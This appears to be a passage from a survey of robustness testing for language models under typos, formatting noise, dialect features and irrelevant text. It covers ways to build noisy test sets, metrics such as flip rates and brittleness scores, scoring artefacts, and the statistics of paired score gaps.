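**Character errors.** *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing mistakes in 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts an extra letter, drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a trained typist would type with different hands. The chance of choosing a word is proportional to the square root of its length, so a 12-letter word is twice as likely to get a typo as a three-letter word.

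Designers can add noise by substituting, joining, splitting or deleting words. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) joins and splits words, and deletes only very common ones, such as "of".

One way to add noise is to reword the test inputs. In *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021) used a program to translate English texts into German and back. They rejected any result whose length differed from the original's by more than 35%, but this rule cannot detect a change of meaning. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword questions. They warn that a language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier. A small drop in score on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

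**Formatting noise** changes a question's layout or punctuation but not its words. *Brittlebench* includes versions of the question with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end.

Some noise imitates non-native or dialect features. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a rule-based program to omit articles, change word order and break subject-verb agreement. The program's eight settings draw on features of speakers' first languages, such as Arabic or Mandarin, but Liu and colleagues stress that the results are not samples of how any real group writes.

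**Irrelevant text.** In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) adds plausible but irrelevant sentences, or pads the question with inessential detail. If a system retrieves documents before answering, a designer can also add a document on the right topic that doesn't contain the answer. A document containing a wrong answer would instead test how the model handles conflicting information.

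### Checking that the right answer survives

If a typo turns £2 into £3 in the pen question, the right answer becomes £12 and the answer key is wrong. The key is also wrong if a program deletes "not" from "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" A model that answers the altered question correctly then loses a point, and the tester mistakes the designer's error for a weakness in the model.

Designers can prevent some of these errors with rules. MulTypo never alters digits or number words, and *Brittlebench* protects mathematical expressions from typos. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, since people mistype numbers too. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) limits itself to two safe changes to arithmetic problems, renaming the characters and rewriting numbers in an equivalent form, such as "60 percent" for "60%". It still discards every pair in which the change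 made the problem ambiguous.

Golsefid's procedure combines a rule with two checks by language models. The rule is that the altered problem must contain all the original numbers. For most kinds of noise, a model also checks that the new text implies the original. When the noise consists of added sentences, a second check tests whether they are irrelevant, because an added sentence can change the problem while leaving every original statement in place. For example, "The shop is giving everyone half off today" halves the price of the pens.

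Human reviewers can catch what the rules miss. In *Brittlebench*, an alteration passes if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. Three experts checked samples of the four riskiest kinds of noise, and GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions, rejecting five (0.2%). In some of these, the program had split the phrase "greater than" or deleted a word that linked two quantities. But GPT-5 and the experts disagreed on 6% of the cases both had judged. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, the experts probably rejected considerably more than 0.2%.

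Liu and colleagues found far more damage. Two people compared each altered prompt with the original, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed only if it kept both its overall meaning and its key information.

| Alteration | Prompts that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| MulTypo, rate 0.1 | 88.3 |
| MulTypo, rate 0.4 | 76.7 |
| MulTypo, rate 0.7 | 63.3 |
| Non-native features, eight settings | 60.0–73.3 |

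The stricter criterion probably explains part of the contrast with *Brittlebench*. A question can lose some of its meaning and still have the same answer, especially if the answer options are intact. The prompts also included writing tasks with exact instructions, which a single typo can spoil. The percentages are rough because each typo rate had only 45 prompts. In another sample, prompts with both typos and non-native features passed more often than those with typos alone, presumably because the source prompts differed.

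If over a third of the prompts lose something essential at a typo rate of 0.7, a large drop in scores cannot be attributed entirely to the model's fragility. The safest remedy is to exclude those prompts and compare scores on the clean and noisy versions of the rest.

In translation, altered sentences vary in how much of the original meaning they keep. Michel proposes asking people to rate the similarity of the original and altered sentences from 0 to 5. An alteration counts as a successful attack only if it damages the translation more than the source. With both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the two source sentences plus the relative drop in translation quality must exceed 1. If the altered sentence keeps 0.9 of the meaning and the translation loses 0.3 of its quality, the sum is 1.2, so the attack succeeds and most of the loss comes from the model rather than from the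 change in meaning.

### Artificial errors and real ones

Artificial noise is easy to generate, and every noisy item has a clean version, but the noise may not resemble the errors people make. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) made an early comparison of artificial and real errors in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' writing, and put them into the source sentences of a translation test. They also made artificial errors by swapping or scrambling letters, or by replacing one letter in each word with a neighbour on the keyboard.

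BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. One German-to-English system's score fell from 34.8 on clean text to 14.0 with real errors and 6.4 with keyboard errors. The collection of real errors had misspellings for only 40% of the German test words, while the program put a keyboard error in every word, so these scores don't show that real errors are easier to handle.

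The training experiments give clearer evidence. Belinkov and Bisk trained a simple French-to-English model on text with different kinds of errors, with these BLEU scores:

| Training text | Test with keyboard errors | Test with real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Real errors | 5.3 | 27.5 |

Training on artificial typos helped greatly with artificial typos but hardly at all with real misspellings, and the reverse was also true. A good score on artificial typos was therefore poor evidence that these small models could handle real misspellings. Current models have been trained on much more misspelled text, so the two abilities may be less separate in them.

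Real writing contains other noise besides misspellings. Michel and Graham Neubig built MTNT (Machine Translation of Noisy Text), released in 2018, from noisy Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese. They looked for comments to which a language model trained on clean sentences assigned a low probability. For English and French, they also required at least one word that didn't appear in the clean text. Professional translators wrote the reference translations, giving about 1,000 test sentences for each of four language directions.

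The comments in MTNT include slang ("tbh"), emojis, dialect, missing words and switches between languages. A spelling checker found 2.18 errors per 100 words in the English test set, compared with 0.21 in a standard set of news sentences. Michel notes that MTNT has fewer systematic misspellings and more variety than Belinkov and Bisk's artificial test sets.

An English-to-French system that scored 33.5 BLEU on news scored 21.8 on MTNT. Further training on other Reddit comments raised its MTNT score to 29.7. The comments also differ from news in topic and style, so noise doesn't account for all of the original drop. MTNT has no cleaned-up version of the same comments, so the effect of noise can't be measured separately. The selection method favours unusual text, so the test set is probably noisier than Reddit as a whole.

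*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial noise recovered between 20% and 50% of the BLEU that systems had lost to real spelling mistakes, but made no significant difference on MTNT. Random letter changes can prepare a model for some misspellings, but they contain no slang or dialect.

Newer programs, such as MulTypo, imitate typing more closely. Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. For English, participants accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 sentences from MulTypo and 4.8 of the 15 from a program that ignored keyboard layout. The difference was significant in every language except Arabic. Language models also performed better with MulTypo's errors than with the cruder ones, perhaps because their pretraining text contains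 similar mistakes. Tests that change letters at random may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary typos harm performance.

### Score drops and flip rates

Suppose a model answers 80% of clean four-option questions correctly and 72% of the noisy versions. There are three common ways to express the loss:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 80 − 72 | 8 points |
| Relative drop | 8 / 80 | 10% |
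| Share of the margin above chance | 8 / (80 − 25) | 14.5% |

Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, use the last of these. Leaving aside their sign convention, the formula is

(b − s) / (b − r)

where b is the score on clean items, s the score on noisy items and r the score expected from random guessing. The correction matters most for weak models. If a model falls from 30% to 25% on four-option questions, the relative drop is only 17%, but the model has lost its entire advantage over guessing. For the same reason, the measure is unstable when the clean score is close to chance.

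None of these figures shows how many answers changed. Suppose the test above has 100 questions. Noise makes 14 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, which gives the net loss of 8. On another 5, the model switches from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes, is 25%.

*perturber* (2026) describes a program for altering text. When the program replaced words with others that people often confuse with them, accuracy barely changed for any of the models tested, but each model changed about 50 answers. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers (the flip rate) under one kind of noise, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. The model that lost 6 points switched more often from one wrong answer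 to another.

*Fragile Reasoning* defines a flip more narrowly, counting only the items that a model gets right in the original version and wrong in the altered one. By that definition, the flip rate in the example is 14%. Flip rates from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same definition.

A model that chooses its words partly at random may also change its answer when it gets the same question twice. A tester can run the clean questions twice and compare the share of answers that change, or flip rate, with the flip rate under noise. If 5% of answers change without noise, a flip rate of 7% under noise is unremarkable. Estimating the uncertainty of such comparisons calls for a paired calculation, because both versions come from the same items.

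### Several variants and levels of noise

An average over many variants can hide a bad result on one of them, so Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop within each group of alterations and the range between the best and worst scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points with added quotation marks and gained 1.5 with added spaces. The largest drop was therefore 1.9 points and the range about 3.3.

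The largest drop tends to grow with the number of variants, because each one is another chance for a low score. *Brittlebench* has six kinds of change to words but only three kinds of padding, so the largest drops for the two groups are not strictly comparable. A stricter worst-case measure counts an item as correct only if the model gets every variant of it right. A model that scores 80% on each of five variants could score anywhere from 80% on this measure, if it fails the same items every time, to zero, if it never fails the same item twice.

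*Brittlebench* also measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Each result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total variance is the variance between items, because some are harder, plus the variance within items, because a model can get the same item right in one wording and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the within-item variance divided by the total.

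For example, suppose a model always gets 60% of items right, always gets 20% wrong, and gets the other 20% right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within items is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%. If the model then learns to answer all the items it always got wrong, the score rises to 0.05 / 0.09, or about 56%, although wording affects the same number of items. A very accurate model can therefore have a high brittleness score, so it helps to compare the score with the flip rate.

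Testing several levels of noise produces a curve of accuracy against noise level. Golsefid uses five levels for each kind of noise and defines the collapse point as the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's clean score. For a model that scores 80% on clean items, the threshold is 64%. If it scores 79%, 77%, 72%, 63% and 51% at the five levels, its collapse point is level 4.

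For most kinds of noise, a program assigns the level by measuring how much of the text has changed, because a language model told to add heavy noise may add only light noise. The boundaries between levels differ by kind of noise, so level 3 for typos is not equivalent to level 3 for formatting. The 80% rule works badly for models that score near chance. On four-option questions, a model with a clean score of 30% counts as collapsed only if it scores below 24%, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

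Real messages often contain several kinds of noise at once. Liu and colleagues compare the drop in score from combined noise with the sum of the drops from each kind alone. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3-8B lost 18.8 points with the heaviest typos, 19.6 with the Mandarin setting and 37.4 with both, close to the sum of 38.4. The match was not this close on every benchmark, so testing each kind of noise separately cannot replace testing them together.

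### Matching the noise to a use

The right kinds and amounts of noise depend on who will use the model and how. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) bases its rates on studies of real writing. About a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling, so the paper treats a noise level of 0.3 as closest to real use and 1.0 as an upper limit. Using real data is better than picking a number arbitrarily, but the quarter includes deliberate short forms such as "u" for "you", so it does not justify putting a random typo in 30% of words.

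The same error rate may also mean different things in different programs. If each letter has a 5% chance of an error, about 23% of five-letter words will contain at least one, whereas MulTypo at a rate of 0.05 makes one typo for every 20 words. A report on a noisy split should therefore state the unit of the rate and show some examples.

Mille and colleagues chose alterations to suit each task when they built 80 special test sets for GEM, a text generation benchmark. They used NL-Augmenter, a shared collection of programs that other researchers can add to. For English summarising, simplifying and dialogue tasks, they added typos at two rates, removed final punctuation and reworded the text by translation. Some other tasks involve writing a description from a list of facts, for instance about a restaurant. For these, they shuffled the facts rather than the words of a sentence, because the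 order of the facts should not affect the description's content, while shuffling words could easily change a sentence's meaning.

Most of these altered sets have about 500 items to keep the cost down. Mille and colleagues compare each one with the original versions of the same items rather than with the full test set, because an unusually easy selection of items could otherwise hide the effect of the noise.

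The designer also has to decide which parts of the prompt to alter. Zhao and colleagues put typos in the test items but not in the instructions, so that the task would stay clear. If a product's users write their own instructions, however, clean instructions would make the test too easy. Bafna and colleagues found that scores on one classification task depended heavily on whether the noise had altered the three words used as answer labels.

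Bafna and colleagues provide the most systematic method of choosing rates, although they studied dialects and related languages rather than mistakes. They describe the distance from a major language with four settings, each from 0 to 1. The settings cover changes in sounds and spelling, word endings, grammatical words such as "the", and other vocabulary. A vocabulary setting of 0.2 replaces about one in five of these other words with an invented one, which stays the same throughout the text, as it would in a real dialect.

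Their procedure has four steps:

1. Create artificial dialects at many settings and measure how much a model's score falls at each.
2. Compare the words of a real dialect or related language with those of the major language, and count the changes to estimate its settings.
3. Read the expected loss from the curves.
4. Where a test in the real dialect exists, compare the expected loss with the actual one.

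They applied this to BLOOMZ-7B1, a multilingual model, using languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Spanish and their relatives. When the model translated into English, its losses on real languages generally followed the trends from the artificial ones. A designer could use the same approach for typos by collecting messages from the intended users, having people correct them, and setting the program to reproduce those errors.

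In one exception, the model translated Galician 4 BLEU points better than Spanish, although the researchers had chosen Galician as a language absent from its training data. They suspect the data contained Galician text after all, or even the test sentences.

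## What noisy test sets show about language models

Noise lowers the scores of almost every language model in recent tests, but the drop ranges from under one point to more than 20, depending on the model, the task and the kind of noise. A small drop may mean that the model understood the altered question, or that it answered from a cue the noise left intact.

### Typos and stray punctuation

Romanou and colleagues ran *Brittlebench* on eight models and six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives each model's average accuracy on clean questions and the points it lost with three kinds of noise.

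| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss with typos | Loss with runs of extra spaces | Loss with quotation marks at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
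| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

The typo setting was severe, since each word had a 50% chance of an error. GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning, so its performance may drop less in normal use.

A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes were probably small. The average rank correlation between the clean and misspelled versions was 0.82 (1 means the same order), about what three swaps between neighbouring models would produce. Line breaks at each end of the prompt changed the order more, with a correlation of 0.63.

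The largest losses were on HumanEval, where changes to words cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. Its prompts are unfinished Python programs, and the models copied the damaged names into their own code. A broken variable name is a real error in a program, so this kind of noise doesn't suit the task.

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages. The effect of typos depended heavily on the task. With typos in one word in ten, the Qwen models were almost as good at deciding whether one sentence follows from another as they were without typos. In school arithmetic, their accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest typo rate, 0.7.

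The effect of noise also varied by language. At the lowest noise rate, the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their clean score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but only 1.5% in German, and they improved slightly in English. The OLMo models were also most robust in English. The Qwen models, however, lost a smaller share of their score in Arabic, French, German and Russian than in English.

At high error rates, MulTypo's typos may be too easy for models compared with real misspellings. When Zhao and colleagues put misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history into arithmetic problems at a rate of 0.7, one Gemma model got 16.4% right, compared with 38.8% with MulTypo's typos. At a rate of 0.1, the two scores were nearly equal. The Wikipedia collection also contains some replaced words, which can change a problem's meaning and may account for part of the difference.

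The evidence on whether larger models are more robust to noise is mixed. At the lowest typo rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that heavy typos changed 16.0% of a 0.8-billion-parameter model's decisions and 6.0% of a 9-billion-parameter model's. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness, and some small models scored slightly higher with noise than without it.

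Asking a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its accuracy without making it robust to noise. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but that the score fell to 70% when typos swapped letters. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points to three kinds of noise without reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

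Noise can also make a model's confidence misleading. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes systems that act on short user requests only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. The researchers used clean requests to set the threshold to meet a 95% target. Every system met the target on other clean requests but missed it on noisy ones.

### Non-native features and typos together

Liu and colleagues tested four models on text containing typos, features typical of non-native English, or both. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K. "Arabic setting" refers to the program's rules based on features of Arabic.

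| Model | Clean | Typos, rate 0.1 | Typos, rate 0.7 | Arabic setting | Arabic setting and typos, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 88.9 | 69.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 68.1 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 54.5 | 37.2 |

Heavy typos lowered the scores of the two stronger models by 6 to 7 points and those of the two weaker ones by about 19. The Arabic setting lowered all four models' scores by 22 to 27 points. Such similar drops in different models suggest that the program had made many of the problems unanswerable. This fits Liu and colleagues' human checks, in which more than a quarter of the prompts altered in this way had lost something essential.

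Combining the two kinds of noise lowered GSM8K scores by roughly the sum of the losses each caused alone. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B lost 11 points less than the corresponding sum, perhaps because its score was already approaching the level of random guessing.

The effect of typos also depends on how a benchmark scores replies. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys exact instructions, heavy typos lowered GPT-5.2's score from 78.4% to 52.9%. On AlpacaFarm, where another model compares each reply with a reference reply, the score fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. A misspelled keyword can make an exact instruction impossible to follow even when the general request is still clear.

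### Irrelevant user preferences

Some chat services save users' personal preferences and add them to later prompts. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such preferences make models answer factual questions wrongly. It gives 14 models multiple-choice questions with a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise answers, and in some tests also adds irrelevant ones, such as being vegan. None of these should change the right answer.

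The breakage rate is the share of a model's right answers that become wrong when a preference is added. With a relevant preference, it was 5% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. Some of these answers might have changed even without a preference, so the lowest rates may overstate the preference's effect. On TruthfulQA, requests for context or practical examples caused more errors than requests for clarity.

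Adding irrelevant preferences had little effect on the breakage rate of most models, but it made them fail more often to follow the relevant preference. The breakage rate did rise by 20% for Janus-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on preferences.

### How much of the loss comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier researchers reported. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions around each question and tested seven models on six benchmarks.

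The answers were scored in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without using a full reply. For open questions, it usually relies on a program that extracts the answer by fixed rules. In the alternative method, another language model reads the whole reply and judges whether it matches the right answer.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge scored the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average rank correlation between versions, for four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, however, conventional scoring with a program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

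Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark a sample of the answers, and their marks agreed closely with the judge's. But the study still found some real sensitivity to wording. On 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 versions changed whether the model was right, and on GPQA the figure was 48%. The study covers only reworded instructions, so it doesn't show that losses from typos are artefacts too.

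In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting the models reason freely and then state a final answer inside a marked field, so the multiple-choice scores do not depend on the probabilities of the options. But a program still has to find the marked answer. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, far below what guessing would score on questions that mostly have four options, so it must often have given no answer that the program could read.

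The *Brittlebench* results on GSM8K raise the same doubt. Qwen3-32B got only 65% of the clean problems right, although the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B got 87% in Liu and colleagues' test. Padding cut Qwen3-32B's score to 20%, and unreadable answers may also explain some of that fall.

Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest how large this effect could be. In their analysis of step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. Three kinds of noise lowered the model's score without reasoning by an average of 2.8 points in that analysis, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. The reasoning analysis also gave more weight to large benchmarks such as MMLU, which may account for much of the difference.

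Scoring is less likely to explain the losses that Zhao and colleagues found, because they put typos in the questions and left the answer-format instructions intact. The large effects of quotation marks and padding in *Brittlebench* are much less certain.

### Corrupted sentences and shortcuts

A model can give stable answers on a noisy test set because it ignores most of the text, so a small loss doesn't necessarily show that it understands the question despite the noise. *GLARE* (2026), which tests a system for turning questions into database queries, calls one such result "merely deafness to syntax".

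In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) damaged test items so badly that a high score from a language model would be suspicious. Most of their tests use pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Their 19 alterations include deleting all nouns or all verbs, shuffling the words, and removing the premise.

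Suppose the premise is "The dog slept on the sofa" and the hypothesis is "The dog was not asleep". Without nouns, they become "The slept on the" and "The was not asleep". A model could still answer "contradiction" because of the word "not", which is a common sign of contradictions in MNLI.

The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, a benchmark whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. They measured R, the percentage of its margin above chance that each model kept when the items were damaged. Some models gave nearly the same answer to every damaged item, so where possible the researchers corrected for a general preference for one answer. Without this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI would have been 22% instead of 49%.

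The table shows R when the items had no nouns. The last two columns are for new items that the researchers made for this test.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style | New items without known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
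| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Every model kept more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI, though the difference was small for Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering. MNLI is old and widely available, so the models might have memorised it. To check this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of those from MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation explained the difference. Models also lost about as much performance on items whose premises were in the data as on the others. The search matched only exact sequences of words, so it could have missed reworded copies.

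The evidence for shortcuts is stronger. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 54.3% of the MNLI items right, compared with a third for guessing. When the researchers deleted the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items this classifier solved than on the rest. The advantage reversed when they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and similar words. Most of the commercially hosted models did not show this pattern on MNLI, so the researchers could not rule out memorisation for those models.

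The new items avoid this uncertainty because their premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models' training data. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some imitating MNLI and some avoiding its best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items whose labels matched those answers. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 pairs taken from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

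Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style. The gap was 4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25 for Qwen3.8-27B. When only nouns and verbs remained, the pattern reversed, and the seven models tested kept 42% to 59% of their performance on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. The two groups of items also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, but it is hard to see why length would produce this reversal. Memorisation cannot explain it, since the items were new.

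The models got 93% to 98% of undamaged items right when the cues were absent, so these results do not show that they fail to understand the sentences. But MNLI cannot distinguish a model that draws the inference from one that relies on the cues. A small drop in score from typos on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

A model may also know the answer already. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from biomedical yes-or-no questions, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The questions themselves contained few clues to the answers, so the models were probably relying on biomedical knowledge.

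### Robustness and skill at the task

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness comes mainly from skill at the task, though many researchers treat it as a separate ability. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to GPQA. They ran each item 24 ways, varying the wording, solved examples, random added text or the randomness of the model's output. They counted a model as robust on an item only if all 24 answers agreed, whether or not they were correct.

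Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across the 54 combinations of model and dataset. On the film reviews, all the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered 81% to 94% of the items consistently. On a separate benchmark of questions about tables, the correlation between average accuracy and robustness across datasets was 0.91.

Part of this link follows from how the measures are defined. A model that gets every version of a question right is automatically consistent, but one that gets them wrong may give different wrong answers. The researchers try to allow for chance by calculating how often a model of the same accuracy would be consistent if each version were an independent trial. At 95% accuracy, it would get all 24 versions right only 0.95²⁴ ≈ 29% of the time. But errors are not independent, because a hard question is usually hard in every wording, so ordinary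 models should do better than this baseline.

The datasets also differ greatly in difficulty, which makes a strong overall correlation easier to obtain. Models with similar accuracy on one dataset can still differ in robustness. On BoolQ, the accuracies of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

Other tests also contain exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had almost the same clean accuracy in *Brittlebench*, but Qwen lost twice as many points to typos as Claude. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models sort requests by what the user wants. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B. The exact ratio is uncertain because the researchers altered only 500 requests,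 once each.

That study also casts doubt on Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' conclusion that different alterations act as roughly the same kind of noise. Typos did by far the most damage, while putting everything in lower case did no measurable damage.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it is likely to improve as models master each task. Their evidence supports expecting more consistent answers on easy tasks than on hard ones, but it is much less useful for choosing between two models with similar clean scores. They did not test closed models or deliberate attacks.

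### Training on noisy text

Developers can try to make a model more robust by adding noise to its fine-tuning data. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on about 123,000 examples. They varied the share of altered instructions from 0% to 100% across runs, and made the alterations by deleting, replacing, inserting, shuffling or misspelling words.

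The gains from noisy fine-tuning were small. On MMLU with every test instruction altered, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.9% after clean fine-tuning and 69.2% when all the training instructions were noisy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 50.6% after clean fine-tuning and 54.8% when half the training instructions were noisy. But the model had scored 54.9% before fine-tuning, so the noise mainly prevented the loss that clean fine-tuning caused.

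The GSM8K results are hard to trust. After fine-tuning on clean data, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 13% when a quarter of the test instructions were noisy and 45% when all were. Accuracy should not rise with noise. The figures would make sense if the scoring had counted the unaltered problems as wrong.

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) made 198 fine-tuned versions of six programming models. Training on altered problem descriptions usually reduced the performance drop from noise by about 4% to 6%, but it also usually lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about 1% to 3% compared with fine-tuning on unaltered descriptions. Whether the training is worthwhile therefore depends on how noisy users' descriptions are.

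Both groups used the same kinds of noise in training and testing, so their noisy test sets are same-source in their noise, even if the questions are new. A better score may mean only that the model has learned to handle one program's alterations, as happened in Belinkov and Bisk's early translation experiments.

To test for broader robustness, a developer could leave one kind of noise out of the training data and then test on it. For example, a model trained on text with swapped and missing letters could be tested on real misspellings or missing words. If the training improves its score on these too, the model has probably learned more than the patterns produced by the program that made the typos.

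## Reading same-source, recent and noisy scores together

A benchmark can include all three kinds of test set, with the same-source score as the reference. The recent items can keep the same source, question writers and selection rules, and the noisy items can be altered copies of the same-source items. Each shifted set then differs from the same-source set in one intended way, so the benchmark gives two generalisation gaps, one for time and one for noise.

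The two gaps need different calculations because a tester can compare each noisy item with its clean version, but the recent items are new questions with no older counterparts.

### A worked example

Suppose each split has 500 items and a model gets these results:

| Split | Right answers | Score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source | 420 | 84 | – |
| Recent | 380 | 76 | 8 |
| Noisy | 400 | 80 | 4 |

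The standard error of a gap is the standard deviation it would have, from sampling error alone, if the tester repeated the test with new items. For two splits with different items, scores p₁ and p₂ and n items each, it is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the recent gap, this gives a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/500 + 0.76 × 0.24/500) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points. The 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the 8-point gap, from 3 to 13 points.

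The same formula would give 2.4 points for the noisy gap, but it ignores the pairing. Suppose the individual answers changed as follows:

| | Noisy version right | Noisy version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 390 | 30 |
| Clean version wrong | 10 | 70 |

If b answers turn wrong and c turn right, the drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n)

With b = 30 and c = 10, the drop is 4 points and the standard error is √((0.08 − 0.0016)/500) ≈ 0.0125, or 1.25 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. A tester who ignored the pairing would get an interval from about −0.8 to 8.8 points, so could not rule out that noise had no effect.

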